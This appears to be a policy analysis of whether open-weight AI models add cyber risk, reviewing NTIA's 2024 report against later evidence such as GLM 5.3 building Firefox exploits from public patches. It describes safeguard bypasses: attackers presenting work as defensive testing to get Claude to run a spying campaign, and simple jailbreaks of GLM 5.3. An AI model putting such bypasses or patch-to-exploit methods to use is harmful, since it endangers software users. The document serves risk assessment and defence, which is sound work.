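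They tried other ways of improving its performance, such as training it on successful solutions from a stronger model, but none added more than four percentage points. An attacker could also let it try repeatedly. They estimated that it would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That might be acceptable for someone searching open-source code in private, but it would be risky on a live system, where the owner might notice.

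The study has gaps, and Wallace and colleagues listed many of them. The training set was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws from real software. The tools around the model were basic, and other researchers had obtained better results by dividing the work among several agents. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in releasing the model, though it asked outsiders to review the method, including Daniel Kang, a co-author of both Illinois studies. OpenAI adopted 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations.

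A more serious gap is that the researchers compared gpt-oss with several other open models on biological risks, but only with o3 on hacking. They therefore measured its margin over a closed model, which is NTIA's first condition, but not over open models that were already public, which is the third. They based their conclusion that the added cyber risk was small on the model's low absolute ability. This is sensible, since a model that can't break into an easy practice network is unlikely to transform cybercrime, but it doesn't establish how gpt-oss compares with other open models.

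It was still the best evidence available about what a determined attacker could do with an open model, and it was consistent with the cautious view NTIA had taken a year earlier. Wallace and colleagues did not expect this to last, and warned that even small open models might eventually reach the company's "High" risk level. Like Bengio and colleagues, they wanted developers to watch total risk as well as marginal risk.

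### GLM 5.3 and the Firefox patch gap

A year later, on August 14, 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During training, Z.ai had let the model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, which is broadly the kind of training that had done so little for gpt-oss.

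GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models at finding software flaws but well behind at exploiting them, according to figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, it scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to develop working exploits, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

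Researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, tested the model on Firefox, a browser that millions of people use, rather than on a benchmark. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so a security fix appears in the public source code before users receive it in an update. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. During it, anyone who can recognize the fix and work out the flaw from it may be able to attack the version that users are still running.

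Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, asked whether GLM 5.3 could do this by itself. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, a German article on Epoch's full report, the model received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day of that version's release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and gave no further help. Mozilla describes such fixes in the code as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to work out which changes concerned security. In the one-day study, GPT-4 had received a description of each flaw, and it had mostly failed without one.

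The goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. GLM 5.3 did this against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. With this access, a real attacker could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in to a website. Updating would not have protected users, because they already had the newest version.

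All six tests succeeded, but they were not independent, because three of the versions were minor updates to the other three. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. They expect the fix to make later attacks of the same type harder.

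The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker would have to do at least some of that preparation too. Once it was done, each further attack would be cheap, so $1,000 is a better estimate of the cost of a repeat attack than of a first one.

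The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts to attack Google Chrome, but these failed. They did not think this was strong evidence that Chrome was safe from attacks using better instructions or a stronger open model. They also made no claim about how open models affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

Results from other testers suggest that GLM 5.3 was better at building an exploit than at running a whole operation. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 at least once, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading closed models.

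### Does GLM 5.3 add marginal risk?

The Firefox study and other evidence from 2026 are enough to apply NTIA's three conditions roughly, although the study was not designed to measure marginal risk.

Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them without help. This result can't be compared directly with GLM 5.3's, because Anthropic counted individual patches, whereas Epoch's researchers let their model pick whichever fixes looked most useful. The more important difference is that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, while anyone could download GLM 5.3.

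Closed models with safeguards were available to everyone but were apparently much harder to misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion. Ament and colleagues, who had no such interest, saw something similar. They used GLM 5.3 through several hosting companies, including Z.ai, and none blocked the work. Ament's team had described it as a security exercise but noted that their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

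A fuzzer can find inputs that crash a program, and Metasploit can run an existing exploit, but neither can read a week of changes to Firefox, pick out the ones relevant to security and write a new exploit. A skilled person can, but Ament and colleagues wrote that such attacks used to take significant time and expertise unless the attacker had special access to an advanced closed model. They did not measure how long an expert would need with and without GLM 5.3, so the evidence that it gives attackers an advantage over older methods is strong but does not show how large the advantage is.

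GLM 5.3 also seems to have gone well beyond earlier open models. Irregular's result supports this, as does Fasano and colleagues' report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. By NTIA's test, then, the release of GLM 5.3 probably added a real marginal risk in at least one area, exploiting flaws whose fixes are public but have not reached users.

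The Firefox result also affects the assumptions behind the 2024 judgment of low risk. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better tools, and on the whole they did. Mozilla had Mythos Preview months before Z.ai released GLM 5.3, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a dramatic improvement in what such models could find. Anthropic's early-access partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

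Yet GLM 5.3 could still attack Firefox without being better than the defenders' model, because it could start from their work. In an open-source project, a fix can point an attacker to the flaw as soon as it appears in the code, but it protects users only after they install it. The assumption about better tools was correct, but it did not guarantee the low risk that Kapoor and colleagues inferred from it. They had analyzed the discovery of flaws, and in the patch gap the defender has already done much of that discovery.

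### What remains of the 2024 finding

NTIA was right not to claim that open models were already helping attackers exploit software. It could have been more definite, since every open model in the studies it cited had failed completely. It was also right to expect that how much open models help would depend on the type of attack and the attacker's skill. The gpt-oss study suggests that caution about the size of the risk was still justified in August 2025.

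NTIA's suggestion that models might merely continue an old trend was poorly supported from the start. The report's endnotes included evidence that a closed model could exploit most of a set of real flaws by itself, which the free tools of the time could not do. The trend has continued in one sense, because attacks that once required an expert have again become cheaper and easier to obtain. But a continuing trend can still have drastic effects, and NTIA did not estimate how fast this one was moving.

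NTIA's finding that the marginal risk was "unclear" no longer holds as a general statement about finding and exploiting software flaws. An open model can now produce working exploits for current versions of a major browser. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts recent open models only four to seven months behind closed ones.

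It is still unclear how many more people attackers will harm with this ability. None of these studies counted real victims. The Illinois group and OpenAI worked in sandboxes and simulated networks, and Epoch's researchers attacked their own copies of Firefox. A criminal with $1,000 might find it easier to buy stolen passwords. Mozilla and Google also now ship browser updates every week, which shortens how long such an exploit is useful, although GLM 5.3 needed less than two days to build one.

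## Would attackers choose open models, and for what?

The risk that open weights add depends partly on attackers' habits and preferences. A model that can break into Firefox is dangerous only if someone uses it for that. Attackers had working methods long before AI, and those who want a model's help can often get it from a closed one.

In its *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA said that open models might help attackers most, in the near term, with phishing and other social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person instead of breaking software. It thought the benefit would probably depend on the attacker's skill. It also said that hackers might not want to spend time and money changing tools that already worked, but that wide distribution of these models might increase the number of attacks beyond what law enforcement could handle. In the geopolitics chapter, NTIA added that foreign adversaries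 might use closed models even when open ones were available.

Nearly all of these claims contain a "may" or a "might", so later events can't strictly refute them, but those events can still show which possibilities mattered.

### Phishing and the attacker's skill

For the first two claims, NTIA relied on the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, used classified intelligence and public sources to forecast how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years. The rating scale, from lowest to highest, was minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

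| Activity | Highly capable states | Other states, companies selling to states, organized crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other social engineering | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
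| Moving through a network after a break-in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices' gains in phishing have the highest rating in the table. AI can write a convincing message without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal a fraud. More advanced uses, such as generating malware that security filters miss, would require both expertise and good training data. NCSC thought that only highly capable states might have enough malware to train a model to do this.

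The malware row does not fit well with the passage NTIA quoted from the same document, in which NCSC predicts that any limited uplift in this area would go to attackers who are already capable. The table shows more uplift for novices than for organized criminals. NCSC did not explain the difference, but said it was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, so novices could benefit from expertise they lack. NTIA did not mention this resale market, although it makes an attacker's own skill a less reliable limit on what they can do.

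A bigger problem is that NTIA cited the forecast for the uplift that "widely available weights introduce" to phishing, when NCSC had assessed AI in general and did not compare open models with closed ones. The forecast therefore supports the claim that AI would help with phishing, but it does not show that open weights would add anything, which NTIA's first condition for a marginal risk requires.

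Closed models may be hard to guard against use for phishing, because a request for a polite email about a password reset looks like ordinary office work and gives a developer little reason to block it. Open weights could still help someone who wants to send millions of messages without risking an account ban, or to fine-tune a model on stolen correspondence. None of NTIA's sources measured how much difference this makes.

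Evidence about what attackers asked for comes mainly from closed models. In early 2024, OpenAI found that three of five state-linked groups using its services had produced material probably or possibly meant for phishing. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3% made attack tools such as malware, a more common use than phishing or any other.

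These accounts include only people Anthropic caught, so they are not a fair sample of all attackers. They may undercount phishing, because a phishing email is probably easier to pass off as innocent than malware. NTIA's emphasis on phishing was reasonable for 2024, but it would poorly describe how attackers use AI now.

The claim that attackers' gains from AI vary with skill has held up better. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told MSSP Alert, a trade publication, that less sophisticated attackers tend to use AI "to their detriment". The makers of the FunkLocker ransomware, for example, used it so badly that analysts could easily decrypt the locked files. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* describes an expectation that the most advanced AI-enabled operations will stay with highly capable states, which have the data and expertise to fine-tune models or build their own. But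 the prediction is a very safe one, because it leaves open whether beginners or experts gain more. That seems to depend on whether somebody has already packaged the difficult parts for them.

### What CrowdStrike saw of Llama 2

NTIA gave one example of criminals using an open model. It wrote in the main text that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials, but wrote in an endnote citing the same news article that the model "has already helped" them. The article, *Cybercriminals are using Meta's Llama 2 AI, according to CrowdStrike* (2024), supports only "may have helped".

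CrowdStrike studied an attack by the criminal group Scattered Spider on a North American financial company. The attackers used a script for PowerShell, Microsoft's program for automating tasks, to download users' "immutable IDs". CrowdStrike inferred from the script's layout that they had used AI. Each step consisted of one comment, the command and a new line, a pattern that matched the output of Llama 2 70B. But CrowdStrike also compared the script to ChatGPT's output, and concluded only that the group "likely relied on an LLM" (large language model).

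There is fair evidence that the attackers used a language model and weaker evidence that it was Llama 2. Other models can lay out code the same way, and so can a tidy human programmer. Even if Llama 2 did write the script, a closed model would probably have written the same routine automation for anyone who claimed to be a system administrator. The case suggests that criminals were willing to try an open model, but not that it let them do something they otherwise couldn't.

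CrowdStrike did not present the case as typical. It reported "only rare concrete observations" of attackers probably using generative AI, and cautioned that such use leaves few traces.

### Did hackers change their tools?

Kapoor and colleagues suggested that hackers might not bother to adopt open models, which for a while fitted CrowdStrike's observations. A year after the Llama 2 case, CrowdStrike's *How adversaries are using GenAI for information and computer network operations* still described attackers' use of generative AI as "largely iterative and experimental".

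This soon changed. CrowdStrike (2025) reported in August 2025 that attackers were using generative AI to scale up their operations, and that hackers linked to North Korea had used it to infiltrate more than 320 companies. According to CrowdStrike (2026), AI-enabled activity by attackers rose 89% in 2025. Cyber Daily's *AI now ‘embedded’ within the cyber adversary ecosystem* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had found by August 2026 that both state and criminal hackers commonly used AI to develop resources and gain initial access to their targets.

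CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and an increase of 89% is hard to interpret without the starting number. The figures also combine open and closed models. Still, the company had no obvious reason to play down the threat in 2024, so the change in its own account is fairly convincing.

NTIA seems to have imagined each hacker weighing the effort of rebuilding a personal set of tools, but other people did much of that work. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes NCSC's warning of November 24, 2026 about "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages originally designed for authorized security tests that let AI agents carry out attacks. NCSC named six and considered Artex the most prominent. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. An attacker who picks up a ready-made package needs far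 less effort than NTIA assumed, so has much less reason to keep to old habits. The claim about tools was right for about a year and is now out of date.

### OpenAI's argument and NTIA's reply

On February 14, 2024, two weeks before NTIA published its request for comment, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, which it had identified with Microsoft's help. Two of the groups had ties to China, and the others to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), they mostly used its models for modest tasks such as translating papers, looking up public information and fixing code. OpenAI thought its models gave them only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI could do.

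In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) used the episode to argue for keeping some weights closed. It wrote that if the weights of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without contacting the company. The company could then not have disrupted them. The think tank CNAS (2024) made the same general point.

NTIA also reasoned that adversaries might use closed models again, because the groups had used them when they could have downloaded open ones.

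OpenAI's argument is about what a developer can do once an attacker has chosen its model, while NTIA's is about which model the attacker will choose. Both could be right, in which case closed models would be misused more, but their developers would also have more chances to stop it.

NTIA's reply has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4 was far better than the open models of early 2024, so the groups may have chosen it only for its quality, and that preference could disappear if open models caught up. Second, OpenAI could detect the groups because they used its service, but nobody has a comparable list of people who run downloaded weights on their own computers. Known cases would therefore involve mostly closed models even if attackers used open ones just as often.

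OpenAI's argument is sound but limited, because closing a hacker's account does not necessarily stop the hacker. OpenAI did not report whether the groups returned under other names or moved to an open model. By its own assessment, the groups had received little help, so the closures probably prevented little immediate harm. They were mainly useful for showing OpenAI what such groups wanted from a model.

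### Later evidence on the choice

The best example for both sides is from November 2025, when Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, another law firm's summary, the group directed Anthropic's closed model, Claude, at about 30 targets worldwide, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

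As NTIA had predicted, a well-resourced foreign adversary chose an American closed model when it could have used an open one, including one of several from Chinese developers. The campaign also supports OpenAI's point, since Anthropic could see it and intervene. But Anthropic's control over the weights allowed it to interrupt the campaign only after the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards, by presenting their work as a security company's defensive tests, and had tried to break into their targets.

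By 2026, open models were a more attractive alternative for attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai and the predecessor of the model used against Firefox. SaferAI put it only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

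NTIA had worried mainly that people would remove the safeguards from open models. With GLM-5.2, an attacker with tasks like SaferAI's would have had no safeguards to remove. Removing safeguards takes some skill, so this makes the model convenient for novices who might have struggled to do it.

The contrast with closed models is less stark outside a benchmark. A model that refuses a request in a test may still help a patient attacker with a good cover story, like the one the Chinese group used. The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" in closed models from xAI and Google. These are ways around the safeguards that work on many kinds of request. xAI and Google can block a jailbreak after someone finds it, whereas Z.ai can do so only on its own hosted service. SaferAI's result shows that an attacker would have had an easier time with GLM-5.2,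 but not how many attackers used it.

NCSC's warning of November 2026 is better evidence of actual use. Martin reports that NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs largely to the new frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models had evidently become part of ordinary attacks, but so had a third option that neither OpenAI nor NTIA had discussed in this dispute, buying access to a closed model from someone with no right to sell it. CrowdStrike has also seen criminals hijack companies' paid access to models, a practice known as "LLMjacking".

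Resold access weakens OpenAI's argument without refuting it. The developer still receives the requests and can cut off the account, but the account may belong to an innocent customer, and the attacker can buy access to another. Resold access also makes the marginal risk of open weights harder to estimate, because some attackers would turn to resellers if open models were unavailable. Martin doesn't report what share of attackers use each, or compare the damage.

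NTIA was therefore right that attackers would keep using closed models when open ones were available, but that doesn't mean they had little use for open ones. Many attackers probably have no settled preference and use whichever cheap model will do the job.

### More attacks, and who has to deal with them

The rise in attacks that NTIA thought possible took more than two years to become visible. Early in 2026, Britain was handling four nationally significant cyber incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), and that rate had held fairly steady since the previous October. As late as September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks.

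In early November, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

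The rise in AI-assisted attacks that NCSC described is not necessarily an equal rise in all attacks, because some hackers may simply have added AI to what they were already doing. But NCSC also said that organizations in several sectors were reporting incidents caused by the new frameworks, which it considered faster, more thorough and cheaper at scale than people working without them. This is close to the increase in scale that NTIA had in mind.

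NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But it still described the frameworks as an "uplift in capability", which makes sense if uplift includes doing the same thing faster and at lower cost. A forgotten password or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes.

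None of the evidence here shows that any of this has overwhelmed law enforcement. NTIA may also have picked the wrong bottleneck. NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, so much depends on how quickly ordinary organizations fix known weaknesses, long before the police become involved. The current frameworks are also "noisy", meaning defenders can easily detect them, though NCSC warned that later ones might prioritize stealth.

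## Do open weights help defenders as much as attackers?

The cheap open models that attackers were using by late 2026 were just as available to defenders. A hospital's security team can download the same weights as a ransomware gang. NTIA counted defenders' access as a benefit of openness, but did not decide whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### The benefits NTIA counted

Open weights give defenders privacy, which matters when a company investigating a break-in has to search records full of passwords and customer data. A firm that only wants to sort suspicious network traffic from normal traffic can also save money by adapting and shrinking an open model for that job.

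NTIA also expected defenders to use any new offensive ability themselves, since developers can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their own software. Finally, security teams test their defenses by imitating likely attackers. If foreign hackers use advanced models, the testers need legal access to similar ones, or the tests will be too easy.

These are sensible arguments, but NTIA had little evidence for them. Its named example was Security-BERT, a small model that detects cyberattacks. NTIA conceded in an endnote that Security-BERT was not a dual-use foundation model, because it lacked the "tens of billions of parameters" in the definition. BERT-type models usually have a few hundred million parameters at most. In the same endnote, NTIA suggested that Security-BERT might still indicate what larger models could do.

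Security-BERT also does not count as a marginal benefit under NTIA's own test, because such a benefit has to exceed what smaller models already provide. It belongs in the baseline, since defenders could still use it if the government restricted every large open model. To support the claim that open models could find overlooked software flaws, NTIA cited six papers on subjects such as fake news, watermarks and attacks on chatbots. A nearby endnote cites a more relevant study, in which language models helped test machine-learning software for bugs.

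NTIA also conceded that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. A company that can search its own code with its own unreleased model has little need for public weights. Open weights therefore mostly benefit everyone else, who may have fewer people to act on what a model finds.

### CISA's two kinds of harm

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure. In a comment to NTIA, it distinguished harms that a model's deployer (whoever runs the model) intends, such as a cyberattack, from harms the deployer does not want, such as a security hole in a model that a power company uses.

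NTIA repeated CISA's point that harms are easier to prevent when the model's deployer does not intend them. A power company and the developer of the model it uses both want the model to be secure, so the company has no reason to remove the developer's protections, but a criminal who downloads the same model does. Building security into a model therefore helps mainly against harms the deployer does not intend.

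In the blog post *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, CISA officials Cable and Black explained the comment and accepted that malicious deployers would get around many protections. For cyberattacks, they recommended securing the target instead. A web server built without the most common kinds of flaw resists human hackers, automated scanners and AI agents alike. NTIA discusses secure design only for AI models, although more secure target software would do more against the deliberate attacks that most of its cyber section covers.

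Cable and Black also drew on the long debate over publishing security tools that attackers can use. They reported a general consensus among security professionals that such tools help defenders more than they hurt them, partly because attackers often get the tools anyway. That is a good argument for publishing a tool when attackers already have something as good, but it is weaker for the first open model with a given ability, because its release may be how most attackers get that ability.

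### Why the two effects need not cancel out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can find 100 serious flaws in a program already in use. An attacker needs two days to turn them into working exploits. The developer needs 30 days to write the fixes, and users take another 60 days to install them.

| Situation | Flaws the attacker can use | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Both get the model on the same day | 100 | 88 days |
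| The developer gets it 90 days earlier | 0 | |
| The developer gets it 90 days earlier but has staff to fix only 20 flaws | 80 | Until someone fixes them |
| The developer uses it to find and fix the flaws before releasing the program | 0 | |

In every row, the model is equally good at finding flaws. The rows differ in who uses it first, how quickly fixes reach users, and whether the defender has enough people to write them. Computing power also matters, since a developer with only enough to search a fifth of the code will miss most of the flaws.

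The table assumes that both sides find the same flaws. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a CNAS report, treats it as an open question whether a stronger AI system finds everything a weaker one does. If not, an attacker with a worse model may still find something the defender missed. Firefox gives some reason for concern. In spring 2026, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of the browser. That November, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported 81 more, all previously unknown. Some may have been in newer code, but one search by a strong model evidently does not find every flaw in a large program.

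Overall, Withers thought that AI would tend to favor defenders slightly, because it lets them watch huge networks constantly and respond to automated attacks at the same speed. But he described three ways this could reverse.

The first is the cost of running the best models. To use invented numbers again, if a thorough search costs $1,000 per system, a company with 1,000 systems must pay $1 million to check them all, while an attacker can pay $1,000 to check one. Sharing fixes reduces the problem, because one fix to a widely used program protects everybody who installs it. The second is full automation, which could let an attack finish before any human can respond. The third is unreliability. An attacker whose AI fails nine times out of ten can try again, but one bad patch installed by a defender's AI may shut down the business.

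Withers wrote more about these dangers than about the advantages for defenders, but explained that he did so because the consequences would be serious, not necessarily because the evidence was stronger. He also warned that attackers might learn to turn patches into exploits faster than the usual days or weeks. Epoch AI's Firefox study has since shown an open model doing this before users could install the fix.

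### DARPA's contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code from real open-source software, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of these flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. Systems in the semifinal a year earlier found 37% and patched 25%.

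The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were for software written in Java. The systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, a language common in operating systems and industrial devices.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. In the slides, a task means each success, such as proving that a flaw exists or patching it, so finding and fixing one flaw could count more than once. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. The $5,000 figure overstates what a single team would need, because seven teams were searching the same code. Either figure is small compared with the cost of a serious breach.

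The contest is good evidence that AI can help defenders, but weaker evidence that open weights do. Although DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems as open-source software, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits for their models. A defender can therefore benefit from these open tools while paying for a closed model to run inside them.

Making the tools free did not guarantee that anyone would use them, either. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. But Theori, the third-place team, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission.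 Publishing a model's weights would not solve any of these problems.

### Wide release or early access?

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks defenders can win if they get powerful models quickly. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argued on July 1 that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, which they can check before release. He also thought defenders had more to gain, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization and AI adds little to what they can do. Defenders, in his view, are losing and so have a strong reason to change.

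Saxe wanted companies to make advanced closed models widely available, with monitoring for abuse. He also wanted American companies to release stronger open models. His main reason, which had little to do with finding flaws, was that businesses in democratic countries may otherwise come to rely on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. He considered that a much greater risk than the help attackers would get. He also doubted that restrictions could work without more cooperation between the US and China than he thought realistic.

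Saxe was right that the outcome depends on who adopts the technology and how fast. But more defenders help only if they can work on the code that needs fixing, and Theori's experience suggests that many will adopt slowly. His point about skilled attackers also leaves out less skilled ones, who may gain the most. He expected attackers to avoid closed models because developers monitor them, but the Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 did not. He gave no estimate of the Chinese supply-chain risk or the risk of attack, so his comparison of the two is a judgment.

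The main alternative is to give defenders a head start, as in the second row of the table. Withers recommended considering such a phased release for especially powerful tools. Anthropic tried it in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview while keeping it from the public. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to help cover the partners' computing costs, according to Quartz (2026).

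Finding software flaws soon became easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on May 22 that Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Businesses moved faster, since they could fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer to read a report. They used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

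Six months later, the backlog was still large. Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of them, about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity gives a harsher count. Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings on November 2 but marked only 217 as fixed. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the findings were unconfirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) acknowledged that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. But unconfirmed reports also take up maintainers' time. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data,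 rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited just 2 of 442 published flaws that he traced to Anthropic. He took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low count could equally mean that developers fixed most of these flaws before attackers noticed them, which was the purpose of the project.

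The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations and predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which was about as good at finding flaws. Anthropic has since decided to cut its normal wait before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers may soon find the same flaw, but it puts more pressure on maintainers who are already behind.

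Early access still gave defenders a head start that an immediate open release could not have given them. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws before the public could use a model that found them so easily. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started searching for flaws the same day. The advantage was temporary, and it went mainly to organizations with the staff to use it.

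### What open weights add for defenders

The clearest case for open weights comes from Hugging Face, which hosts many of them. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems. Its staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions with closed models, through their APIs. The developers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This analysis sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

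The episode shows almost exactly the benefit NTIA had described two years earlier. It also shows one NTIA had not mentioned, which is that defenders can turn to open models when safeguards on closed models get in their way. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it cautioned that the episode was not an argument against safeguards. The episode also supports Saxe's concern about dependence, since the model that helped was Chinese.

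Developers of closed models can deal with part of this problem by vetting defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access program. Anthropic offers several levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 cyber tasks in which safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users approved for defensive work, and none for approved "red teams", who imitate attackers. With red-team access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Vetted testers can therefore imitate adversaries realistically, as NTIA wanted, without anyone publishing the weights.

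However, vetting does not keep sensitive data inside the defender's own systems, and it helps only defenders who are approved. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need access to advanced cyber tools. Defenders can use an open model without approval, although a small organization may lack the hardware or staff to run a large one.

Under NTIA's test, only benefits that closed models can't provide count in favor of open weights. These benefits include private analysis, emergency work that a closed model refuses to do, and access for people whom vetting programs leave out. Defenders used closed models to find most of the flaws they found with AI in 2026, so those discoveries do not clearly count. Open weights let attackers use a model without refusals or monitoring, which the developers of closed models try to prevent.

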